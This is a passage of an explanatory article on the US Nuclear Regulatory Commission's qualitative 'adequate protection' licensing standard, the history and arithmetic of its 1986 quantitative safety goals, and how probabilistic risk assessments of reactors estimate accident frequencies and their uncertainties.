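# NRC safety goals and risk-informed regulation beside a qualitative licensing standard

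## The licensing standard and the case for adding numbers

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear reactors in the United States. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it may let a reactor run only if it finds that the public will have "adequate protection", a standard that neither Congress nor the NRC has ever defined numerically. In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals for how small the added risk of death should be for people living near a plant. These goals are policy and do not replace the standard in the Act. Regulators have argued ever since about how much weight to give risk estimates in decisions under that qualitative standard.

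### The statutory standard

Congress first authorized the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to license reactors, and the NRC, created in 1974, works under the same authority. The Atomic Energy Act does not define adequate protection. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, Congress left the regulator to use its technical expertise to give the term practical meaning. In its decisions the agency often writes "undue risk" instead. It uses the two phrases interchangeably, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1987).

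In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency must make a positive finding of adequate protection before it licenses a reactor to operate, rather than presume that the plant is safe. For the earlier construction permit, the Court accepted a finding of "reasonable assurance" that a plant of the general type proposed could run safely at the site. Reasonable assurance is the degree of confidence the agency must have that adequate protection will be achieved, and it falls short of certainty. In a D.C. Circuit case (1975), the agency had said that it could not claim absolute assurance.

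When the owner of Oyster Creek, a New Jersey nuclear plant, wanted to renew its license, corrosion had thinned part of the drywell shell, the steel vessel that encloses the reactor. A coalition of citizens' groups argued that reasonable assurance meant 95% confidence that the steel was thick enough. The NRC rejected that argument in a 2009 order. The commissioners wrote that reasonable assurance rests on technical judgment about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations, and does not equal 95% or any other percentage. The owner had to prove compliance by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. The commissioners also cited a 1989 appeals court ruling that adequate protection calls for case-by-case judgment, which the NRC need not replace with a set of objective standards.

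The commissioners had already declined, in 1990, to write a general definition of adequate protection. According to the NRC's history, they presume that a plant that complies with the regulations adequately protects the public, unless new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known one is substantially more likely than previously thought. In practice, therefore, the regulations mostly define the standard, and the AEC and NRC wrote most of them before anyone could calculate the risk of a reactor accident.

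### Judging a reactor without estimating its risk

In 1956 the AEC told Congress that public safety depended on recognizing every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, on reducing the probability of such accidents to "an acceptable minimum", and on containment and isolation if one happened anyway. Probability was part of the philosophy from the start, but engineers had too little operating experience to estimate it. Regulators therefore turned to deterministic requirements, which made plants withstand specified accidents under set assumptions, whatever the estimated probability of those accidents.

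The Oyster Creek shell illustrates how such a requirement works. The engineers specified an accident in which an earthquake strikes while the reactor is shut down, the cavity above it is full of water for refueling, and the pressure inside the drywell is 2 pounds per square inch below the pressure outside. The weight of the water then compresses the shell and could buckle it. General Electric's analysts conservatively treated the shell as if corrosion had thinned it to 0.736 inch throughout the affected region, although measurements put the average thickness substantially higher. Even on that assumption, the stress on the shell was half of what would make it fail. This factor of 2.0 is a safety margin, the distance between the conditions a component is expected to meet and those at which it would fail. The plant's license required the owner to maintain it.

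No one in this chain estimates how often an earthquake will strike during refueling, or how likely the shell is to buckle if one does. The factor of 2.0 is also not the real shell's safety factor. Judge Baratta, one of the licensing judges, thought there was too little information to know the actual factor, though he agreed that it was probably above 2.0. The commissioners accepted the finding of reasonable assurance and told their staff to give extra scrutiny to a more detailed structural analysis that the owner had promised.

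The individual requirements were based on defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that safety does not rest on any one of them or on one analysis being right. The NRC's *Certified Minutes of the ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting* (2000) records an example that Thomas Murley, a former head of the NRC's reactor office, gave to two of the agency's advisory committees. A 1989 document on the Shoreham plant in New York treated the emergency plan for the surrounding area as one layer, along with measures to prevent accidents, to stop them once they had started, and to limit their effects. Norman Eisenberg, an NRC official at the same meeting, explained that margin is the room between expected performance and a limit, whereas defense in depth compensates for performance that nobody expected because knowledge was incomplete. Extra steel in the drywell shell adds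 margin, while an evacuation plan still helps if the engineers have misunderstood how the shell fails.

The NRC's own experts have disagreed about how many layers of protection are enough. Murley denied that defense in depth had ever been a requirement. He called it an after-the-fact explanation, to Congress and the public, of how the agency achieves safety, and pointed out that the staff had judged Shoreham against specific regulations rather than a list of layers. Dana Powers, who then chaired the reactor committee, distinguished a "structuralist" school, which finds the layers embedded in the regulations, from a "rationalist" one, which would reserve them for uncertainties that analysts cannot quantify. Powers saw a possible paradox in the rationalist position, because an analysis decides where to put the protection against its own errors. The objection is serious, and it applies to any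 proposal to remove a layer because a calculation shows that the layer contributes little.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists accident sequences and estimates how often each would occur and what harm it would do. *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), an NRC white paper on regulatory terms, divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A deterministic analysis explicitly addresses the first and third, but includes likelihood only implicitly, when regulators choose which accidents a design must survive. A PRA addresses all three and weights the consequences of each sequence by its frequency. Severe damage to a reactor core is too rare for analysts to count, so they have to predict its frequency. The first PRA of American commercial plants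 was the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, usually called WASH-1400. According to the NRC's history, there was previously no method for quantitatively assessing the safety of light-water reactors, the type that American utilities run. With the study's methods, regulators could estimate which sequences contributed most to a plant's risk and compare the total with a target.

People had proposed targets even earlier. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested that regulators accept or reject accidents according to their frequency and the amount of radioactive iodine they would release. In 1973 the AEC's staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They defined a serious accident as one that caused a radiation dose above the limits in the siting rules,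 such as 25 rem to the whole body. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time experts that advises the agency, proposed the same frequency as an interim criterion, but for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The same number now applied to a more harmful accident, so a frequency target means little unless the event is defined.

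None of these proposals had become policy by March 28, 1979, when the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the worst accident in commercial nuclear power up to that time. Minor equipment failures set it off. Operators who did not realize that the reactor was losing coolant then cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor was severely damaged. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to find out why the accident happened.

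*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, traced much of what it found wrong to people and organizations, including poor training and an unheeded warning that an engineer had given 13 months before the accident. But it also found a flaw in the deterministic method as the NRC had practiced it. Regulators and industry had exhaustively studied the break of a huge coolant pipe, and had come to believe that a plant able to survive it needed little analysis of lesser accidents. License applicants had to analyze accidents with a single failure, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island involved several. The relief valve through which the coolant escaped did not count as "safety-related" because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve did not count because the relief valve stood in front of it. As a result,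 neither had to meet the NRC's design criteria. Instruments that might have helped the operators were missing partly because the industry had objected that they would cover accidents beyond those in the design rules.

The Kemeny commissioners argued that combinations of small failures deserved thorough study because they were likely to happen much more often than huge accidents. Their argument depends on frequency, which deterministic analysis does not quantify.

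On May 16, 1979, within weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, the ACRS recommended that the NRC consider quantitative safety goals. Its members conceded that risk was hard to quantify and that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but they thought goals would give that judgment a standard to be measured against. The President's Commission on the accident, by contrast, said it had not examined how safe is "safe enough", which it tied to wider questions of energy policy that only the political process could settle. It wanted the agency to establish and explain its trade-offs between safety and cost, and to favor a safety improvement unless cost clearly outweighed it. The NRC's own inquiry also urged the agency to state its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC promised an explicit policy statement. The ACRS produced trial goals in 1980, and the NRC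 built its 1986 policy on that work.

### Words alone and numbers alone

The history of the "backfit" shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a verbal test alone. A backfit is a new requirement imposed on a plant that already has a permit or license. Under a 1970 rule, the agency could order one if it would provide "substantial, additional protection" that public health and safety required. The D.C. Circuit recounted in 1987 that critics had attacked this rule from opposite sides. The Kemeny commissioners complained that it had not forced the agency to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the chairman of the NRC's own regulatory reform task force complained that the staff's backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and may sometimes have made plants less safe. Both complaints can be true of a test that gives the staff no measure of "substantial",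 since one official may demand a change that another would let pass. The court noted that all the commentators seemed to agree that the rule had failed to make the process systematic.

A qualitative standard leads to inconsistent decisions and, less visibly, leaves the public unable to tell how much risk the agency has accepted on its behalf. Any operating reactor has some chance of a severe accident, and before WASH-1400, regulators who found reasonable assurance were accepting that chance without estimating it. They may have been right to do so, but nobody could check their judgment against a stated level of risk or compare the risk at different plants.

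If a regulator decided by the number alone, that difficulty would disappear, but every error in the calculation would carry over into the decision. In 1987 the ACRS, which had done more than anyone to get the NRC to adopt goals, warned of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". It cited variable data, doubts about whether the data applied, a poor understanding of some physical phenomena, and the incompleteness of any analysis. Incompleteness is perhaps the worst of these, because the result does not show it. An accident sequence that the analysts have not thought of adds nothing to the total, so a plant vulnerable to it looks as safe as one that is not. The committee also observed that the methods of the time dealt mainly with the design of plant systems and hardly with how well people ran the plant, which was where the Kemeny commissioners had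 located the fundamental problems. The committee still thought that the staff and the industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with goals and PRA than without them.

The NRC commissioners reached a similar position in 1990. A sample of PRAs suggested that plants did better than the safety goals required, but the commissioners judged the results too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1998) contained the staff's final draft of terms and definitions for this compromise, and the commissioners approved a revised version in March 1999. They defined a "risk-based" approach as one in which the numerical results of a risk assessment are the sole basis for a decision. The NRC does not endorse this approach for reactors, citing the incompleteness of PRA as one reason, but it allows probabilistic calculations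 to show compliance with particular criteria, such as dose limits. In a "risk-informed" approach, decision-makers consider the results together with other factors, including defense in depth, safety margins and engineering judgment.

In a risk-informed decision, the risk estimate may show that a deterministic rule is stricter than it needs to be, or that the rule misses something and the agency should require more. The definition does not set how much weight the estimate gets. The commissioners placed risk-informed decisions on a spectrum between the purely deterministic and the risk-based, and left the details of each issue to determine where a decision falls. Two officials could therefore both claim to be risk-informed and still disagree about the same plant. Murley, who supported the approach, cautioned in 2000 that it should not become a code word for deregulation.

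On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing that would use more risk-informed methods. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* reports that one change would let plant owners use quantitative risk results to show that a modification stays within the minimal increase allowed for changes made without prior approval. The verbal standard remains in place. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reports that when the agency proposed that same month to drop its requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, it said the new rules would maintain "reasonable assurance of adequate protection".

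## The 1986 safety goals

The NRC issued its policy statement in August 1986, seven years after the ACRS first asked for quantitative safety goals. The statement sets two qualitative goals and two numerical objectives for judging whether plants meet them. The first goal is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The commissioners wanted people who live or work near a plant to be able to go about their daily lives without special concern. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

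### The two health objectives

The numerical objectives, known as the quantitative health objectives (QHOs), compare the risk from a plant with the risks people already face. The first covers prompt death, which in a reactor accident follows soon after a very large dose of radiation. For an average person living within 1 mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. The second is that, for people living within 10 miles of the plant, the risk of dying of cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

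The commissioners chose 1 mile because people within that distance face the greatest calculated risk of prompt death in a major accident, and 10 miles because most of the significant radiation exposure would occur within that range. If nobody lives within a mile of the boundary, analysts must assume that someone lives 1 mile away, so the first objective still applies.

The commissioners chose the figure of 0.1% by judgment, not calculation. According to the NRC's history, they thought it low enough that a plant's neighbors would have no special concern, but added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Meeting the objectives is therefore good evidence that a plant meets the first goal, but a plant that misses them may still meet the goal.

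Analysts compare the mean of their risk estimate with the limit. A risk assessment gives a range of possible values, and the mean weights each by how probable the analysts think it is. Suppose they see a 90% chance that a neighbor's yearly risk of prompt death is 1 in 10 million, and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 1.1 in a million, 11 times the more probable value. An unlikely but bad possibility therefore affects the comparison much more than it would if analysts used their best guess. The commissioners said that using means did not remove the need to understand the uncertainties, and they expected deterministic arguments to balance and support the probabilistic results.

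### From percentages to frequencies

To turn the percentages into yearly limits, analysts need the background risks. The usual figures are 5 in 10,000 a year for accidental death and 2 in 1,000 a year for death from cancer:

- Prompt death: 0.001 × (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 1 chance in 2 million.
- Cancer death: 0.001 × (2 × 10⁻³) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or 1 chance in 500,000.

Because the policy statement fixes a ratio, the limits move when the background risks move. Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, give final death counts for 2023 and 2024. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, give provisional counts for 2025. The death rates in the two publications imply populations of about 335, 340 and 342 million, which yield these limits:

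| Year | Accidental deaths | Prompt-death limit (per year) | Cancer deaths | Cancer-death limit (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 222,698 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 613,352 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2024 | 197,449 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 619,876 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2025 (provisional) | 184,265 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 622,832 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Usual figures | | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The prompt-death limit fell by 19% in two years for reasons unrelated to reactors, while the cancer limit hardly changed. The true fall in the prompt-death limit may be a little smaller, because Ahmad and colleagues expect late records to raise the 2025 count of accidental deaths.

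A moving limit makes sense if the aim is that a plant's neighbors should not notice the difference it makes to their risk. Oddly, it also means that when more Americans die in other accidents, a reactor may pose a greater risk and still meet the objective. Analysts tend to avoid this problem by treating the usual figures as constants. The industry's 2019 guidance for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed in 2020 with clarifications, requires designers to show that the average risk is no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁷ for prompt death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for cancer death. On the 2023 figures, the constant for prompt death was stricter than the policy statement's own ratio, and the constant for cancer was slightly looser. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of reactor risk.

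### The drafts, 1980 to 1986

In October 1980 the ACRS sent the commissioners a trial proposal that was more elaborate than anything the NRC later adopted. It set limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor, on the risk to the most exposed individuals, and on the total number of deaths in society. Each rule had an upper limit, beyond which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower goal. For a large-scale fuel melt the goal was 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that melts would be much rarer than that, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, so it also proposed a limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. This limit would have forced designers to plan for mitigating an accident as well as preventing it.

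The ACRS compared the risk to society as a whole with that of coal power. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, which is slightly more electricity than a 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce in a year. For the same output from a nuclear plant, the committee set an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2.

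It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 "equivalent" deaths, while 1,000 accidents that killed one person each would count as 1,000. Even a plant that met every limit would have to make further improvements if they cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million per equivalent early death averted.

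The ACRS described setting such criteria as a mainly social and political task, and other proposals of the time show how widely reasonable choices could differ. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed limiting an individual's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 20 times the prompt-death limit that follows from the 1986 policy. But the group also wanted to limit deaths in the whole population to 0.1 a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity, a kind of limit that the NRC never adopted.

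After two public workshops in 1981, the NRC published its own draft in February 1982. The draft already included the 0.1% ratio and the 1-mile distance for prompt death, but it applied the cancer limit to everyone within 50 miles. It also included a guideline that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. At that rate, 100 reactors would have an average of one core melt a century. The draft also called for risks to society to be as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC proposed to judge improvements by comparing their cost with the radiation dose they would avert, valued at $1,000 per person-rem. A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, which is the sum of the doses, in rem, to all exposed people.

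The revised text of March 1983 kept the core-melt limit but removed "as low as reasonably achievable" from the second goal. It also confined the $1,000 guideline mainly to plants that missed one of the numerical objectives. Once a plant met them all, the staff should do no further cost-benefit analysis, whereas under the 1980 and 1982 proposals a plant that satisfied the limits still had to consider cheap improvements.

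The commissioners adopted this version for a two-year trial, during which the staff could not use the goals in licensing and nobody could litigate them in the agency's hearings. The staff instead compared the goals with a few general regulatory decisions the agency had already made. The decisions were broadly consistent with the goals, but the staff conceded that this depended on how one applied the goals, viewed the uncertainties and weighed factors outside the goals. With that much latitude, the comparison was unlikely to reveal a conflict, so it gives only weak evidence that the goals would constrain future decisions.

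The trial did produce one important change. A steering group of senior staff recommended averaging the cancer risk over the people within 10 miles instead of 50, and the ACRS agreed. The 50-mile circle has 25 times the area, and most of the people in it live far enough away to receive much smaller doses, so averaging over all of them could hide a high risk to those nearby. The shorter distance therefore made the objective stricter, even though it covered fewer people.

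The final text dropped both the core-melt limit and the $1,000 guideline. In place of the limit, the commissioners said that their regulatory program would aim to provide reasonable assurance that a severe core damage accident would not occur at an American plant. They also proposed, for the staff to examine, that a large release of radioactivity should be less frequent than 1 in a million per year of reactor operation, but they did not define "large". The commissioners kept the two health objectives as separate statements, which the ACRS had insisted on and the staff had opposed. The ACRS had less success on cost-benefit analysis, which it feared would become the main factor in safety decisions. Although the commissioners dropped the $1,000 guideline, they planned to deal with cost-benefit analysis in later guidance.

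Two of the commissioners who approved the statement, James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, added separate views. Asselstine wanted a policy on the balance between preventing accidents and mitigating them. He proposed limiting containment failure to fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents, a limit ten times stricter than the one the ACRS recommended the following year. Bernthal did not disapprove of the text but thought it left too much unsaid. He particularly objected that the health objectives took no account of how many people lived near a plant, so a reactor in New York's Central Park could satisfy them.

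### How many people, and what other harm

Bernthal's objection is arithmetically correct. For a 1,000-megawatt plant with 50,000 people living within 10 miles, the cancer limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year allows an average of 0.1 deaths a year among them. With 5 million people, it allows 10. A plant at that second limit would comply, although it would have exceeded the upper limit on risk to society that the ACRS proposed in 1980. The ACRS pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective limits individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people an accident affects.

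The objection shows that the two health objectives do not measure both safety goals, though they still stand as limits on the risk a plant may impose on its neighbors. The second goal is explicitly about society, and neither objective measures society's total risk or compares nuclear power with coal or any other source of electricity, as that goal requires. The case for treating the two plants alike is that a resident near the second faces no greater risk than a resident near the first, and the commissioners argued that protecting each individual also gives society substantial protection. The policy statement also stressed siting plants in less populated areas, and an analysis in person-rem does add up everyone's dose.

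The goals also leave out some causes of harm. The commissioners excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because they had no basis for measuring those risks, but said they intended to keep them very low by other means. They left out the fuel cycle, which includes making the fuel and handling it after use, because separate studies had found its risks to be quite small. The goals do cover routine emissions from plants, but the commissioners thought these too small to need analysis at each plant.

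Contaminated land is the most serious omission. If a town evacuated in time but nobody could move back, the accident would count against the health objectives only through the cancers it caused. In 1980, the ACRS discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer but proposed no limit because it had no sound rationale for one. The steering group later recommended excluding such losses, beyond their economic value, because they were so hard to quantify.

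The 1986 Chernobyl accident did not change the policy, although the NRC's staff acknowledged in 1997 that it had shown how greatly contamination could affect society. In 2000 the staff again advised against a numerical goal, citing weak tools for predicting contamination far from a plant. After the Fukushima accident, the ACRS supported exploring changes to the regulatory framework to take more account of economic harm. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead, and said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory character as adequate protection.

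These exclusions have different justifications. A small risk can safely be left out of a limit on total risk, but a risk that nobody can measure may be large, and leaving it out makes the total look smaller than it is. Meeting the numerical goals is therefore no evidence of safety with respect to sabotage or contaminated land.

### Goals for the rules and judgment for the plant

The 1986 statement says that the goals do not replace the NRC's regulations and are not meant to be "a sole basis for licensing decisions", though information developed under them may be one factor in such a decision. This left open how the goals related to adequate protection.

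In 1989 the ACRS proposed that the goals play an "important, but indirect" part in defining adequate protection. Because the NRC presumes that complying with its regulations is enough for adequate protection, the committee thought the NRC should test the regulations by checking whether the plants built and run under them, as a class, meet the goals. Two years earlier the committee had suggested estimating the risk at a sample of specific plants for this purpose. On this view, an estimate for one plant is evidence about the regulations and does not by itself decide what happens to that plant.

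In June 1990 the commissioners ruled similarly that adequate protection is a case-by-case finding about a particular plant and site, in light of the whole body of regulations. They said the goals apply generically and the staff should not use them to make specific licensing decisions. They saw no need to amend the policy statement to connect the goals to adequate protection. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000), William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, quotes further instructions from the same ruling. The staff should strive for a level of risk consistent with the goals when writing or revising regulations, and should treat the goals as a definition of "how safe is safe enough" when considering how far to take an improvement.

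This division of labor suits risk estimates because errors that differ from plant to plant partly cancel when analysts average over many plants. A decision about one plant is subject to the full error in that plant's estimate. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the estimates share, such as omitting an accident sequence that everyone missed. It can also hide an unusually dangerous plant, since a class of plants may meet the goals even if one of them does not. The NRC relies on the case-by-case finding, which has no numerical limit, to catch such a plant.

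The comparison can also be evidence that the regulations are too strict. The commissioners wrote in 1990 that the good results from their sample of plants "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". A goal meant to define how much safety the staff should require can also be used to argue for requiring less, and both supporters and critics of nuclear power understood this when the NRC considered rewriting the statement.

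### The failed revision

In 1998 the ACRS asked whether each objective should have both an upper limit and a goal, as in its 1980 proposal. The NRC would act at once if the risk was above the limit, weigh the costs and benefits of reducing it if it was between the limit and the goal, and require nothing if it was below the goal. The 1986 statement has only the goal, so it gives no number at which a plant becomes too dangerous to run.

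Travers recommended against the change. He argued that the NRC's backfit rule already created three similar regions, with adequate protection in place of the upper limit. He also argued that judging adequate protection involves factors a risk estimate cannot fully express, including the quality of a plant's construction, operation and maintenance. The staff would consider defining adequate protection quantitatively only after gaining experience with risk-informed methods. The backfit rule does provide the structure, but that does not answer the committee's point that a very high risk estimate should be enough to trigger action.

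Hardly anyone outside the agency wanted a new statement. At a public workshop in November 1999, a representative of the advocacy group Public Citizen feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations, and doubted that the risk assessments were valid. Industry representatives thought the 1986 statement had worked well. They opposed making core damage frequency (the estimated yearly frequency of accidents that severely damage the fuel) a fundamental goal because they thought it would amount to a new and much stricter standard.

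The commissioners approved most of the staff's proposals in June 2000 but rejected two of the more ambitious ones, which would have made preventing severe core damage a safety goal in its own right and added a sentence saying that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. They also told the staff to state that the goals were not limits. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) submitted a text that followed these instructions and, by his account, reflected practices the commissioners had already approved.

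The Commissioners nevertheless declined to issue the revision. They wanted the staff to concentrate on the agency's new risk-informed programs and to consult them about a more significant revision once those programs had progressed further. The 1986 text had still not changed when the NRC published its history of the goals in August 2025.

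## How a probabilistic risk assessment produces its numbers

To check a plant against the 1986 objectives, analysts must estimate the frequency of accidents that have rarely or never happened. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they break each accident into smaller events, many of which are common enough to count. Lochbaum recounts in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), a critical report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the NRC told every plant owner in 1988 to look for accident vulnerabilities, and that all of them chose to use a PRA.

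### From a broken pipe to a risk of death

Analysts begin by listing initiating events, the disturbances that could lead to core damage if nothing stopped them. A pipe may break, the outside power supply may fail, or water may flood a room full of electrical equipment. They then estimate how often each event happens per year.

For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree that branches at every safety function the plant then needs. Lochbaum reproduces one for a small broken pipe in a boiling water reactor. The first branch is whether the reactor shuts down. If it does, the next is whether the high-pressure injection system can replace the water escaping through the break. If that system fails, the plant can still lower the pressure and use low-pressure pumps. Every path through the tree ends with either an intact core or a damaged one. Analysts calculate a path's frequency by multiplying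 the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the way, given what has already happened.

The branch probabilities often come from fault trees. Analysts start with the failure of a system, such as high-pressure injection, and work backward to the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could cause it.

A Level 1 PRA ends with the core damage frequency, which is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage. In Level 2, analysts assess how the containment would perform after core damage and estimate how often radioactive material would escape. In Level 3, they use weather patterns and population distribution to estimate the harm to health. The 1986 objectives concern Level 3 results, but Lochbaum found that the owners of only a handful of plants had submitted a Level 3 PRA. The NRC usually relies on core damage and early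 release frequencies instead.

### Two pumps and a shared cause

Suppose that a plant loses its normal cooling once in 10 years and has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as the same mistake in maintaining them. The failure probability of 0.01 then splits into 0.0095 for independent failures and 0.0005 for shared ones, and the probability that both pumps fail is

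0.0095² + 0.0005 ≈ 0.00059,

or about 1 in 1,700. Joint failure is six times as frequent as it seemed.

The table shows the calculation for both versions at all three levels, using invented figures throughout. The assumptions are that operators who have lost both pumps fail to connect a fire pump in time in 1 case out of 10, that 5% of core damage accidents lead to a large early release, and that such a release has a 2% chance of killing a particular neighbor.

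| Result | Independent failures | 5% with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail (per demand) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Core damage (per year) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Large early release (per year) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neighbor's prompt death (per year) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

Engineers call this kind of joint failure a common-cause failure, and it limits what redundancy can achieve. If the pumps failed independently, adding a third would make the loss of all of them 100 times less likely. If the shared cause disables all three, the third pump reduces that probability by only 15%. A third pump of a different design, which the shared cause does not affect, would restore the hundredfold reduction.

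The result also depends heavily on the 5% share, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Joint failure is about twice as frequent as under independence if the true share is 1%, and about 11 times as frequent if it is 10%.

Some early estimates ignored the possibility that one event could disable several systems. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 General Electric calculation that put catastrophic failure at one in a million per year because each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years. That is correct only if nothing can disable all three together. Raju also considers Fukushima, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail that year is about 1 in 100 billion.

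In a competent PRA, analysts would make the tsunami an initiating event and assume that it floods many generators together, rather than treat the generators as independent. Apostolakis notes in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), a defense of the method published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004, that analysts pay particular attention to common causes of failure. The answer would depend mostly on how often such a tsunami strikes, which is also poorly known.

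### Failure rates and human error

For a common valve or pump, analysts can count failures in tests and in service at many plants. They usually assume that the failure rate stays constant, although equipment tends to fail more often when it is new and when it wears out. In a 1998 training course, the NRC told its managers that most PRAs therefore left out aging. Lochbaum illustrates the effects of aging with a pipe at a Virginia plant that eroded until it burst in 1986, killing four workers with steam.

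Human error is harder to estimate. Apostolakis, then a professor at MIT and a member of the ACRS, wrote that analysts had adequate guidance for errors in routine work such as maintenance, but much less for errors during accidents. Guidance was especially limited for "errors of commission", in which the crew takes an action that makes the accident worse, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. Apostolakis added that crews also improvise successful remedies that no PRA includes, so omissions can raise the estimated risk as well as lower it.

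Lochbaum cites a study of 20 operating events by researchers at a federal laboratory in Idaho. Human performance accounted for 5% to 8% of the risk in PRAs, but for an average of over 90% of the importance of the events. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only cases where something had already gone wrong. But the researchers also found that most of the significant human factors in those events were missing from the PRAs of the time.

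One assumption about human behavior can greatly change the result. In an analysis of the spent fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, the NRC assumed that workers would start restoring cooling as soon as the water reached 125°F. Two engineers pointed out that the plant had no temperature instruments to show when that happened. According to Lochbaum, one of the two, the NRC kept the assumption, which lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least 10.

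### What an error band covers

Many PRAs report an error band around the estimate, such as a range that the analysts are 90% confident contains the true frequency. To calculate it, the analysts give each input a range of possible values, draw values from those ranges thousands of times and record how the total varies. The band therefore mainly reflects uncertainty in the data, such as whether a pump fails once in 80 demands or once in 120.

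Analysts handle uncertainty about models differently. They may not know, for example, whether a pump keeps working as its room heats up, or whether a particular water level means that the core is damaged. They often choose one answer, then repeat the calculation with another to see how much the result changes. The uncertainty band does not include these alternatives unless analysts build them into the main calculation.

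Lochbaum's comparison of two plants suggests how large this uncertainty can be. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas have the same design, but their owners used different methods and assumptions. Callaway's analysts found that flooding in Room 3101, which contains electrical equipment, was the most likely route to core damage. At Wolf Creek, flooding in the room with the same number was 10 times less likely to damage the core, and a small broken pipe was 20 times less likely. Differences in operation might explain part of the gap, but Lochbaum reasonably concluded that these results could not show which plant was safer. He also reports a 27% difference in total core damage frequency between two neighboring reactors at Indian Point, New York, but that is small by the standards of PRA.

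In 1987 the ACRS was worried about completeness, the uncertainty over what an assessment leaves out. The NRC wrote in its 1998 guidance, which Lochbaum quotes, that the size of an unanalyzed contribution was "difficult (if not impossible)" to estimate. An error band cannot include that contribution, so an estimate may be much too low even when its band is narrow.

The space shuttle shows the strengths and weaknesses of such a band. According to Apostolakis, some old studies put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, whereas an early PRA gave a 90% range of 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1 in 57. That is slightly above the range, but a true rate of 1 in 76 would still give a 44% chance of at least two losses in that many flights. The PRA was therefore roughly consistent with experience, while the estimate of 1 in 100,000 was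 too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Peer review and Regulatory Guide 1.200

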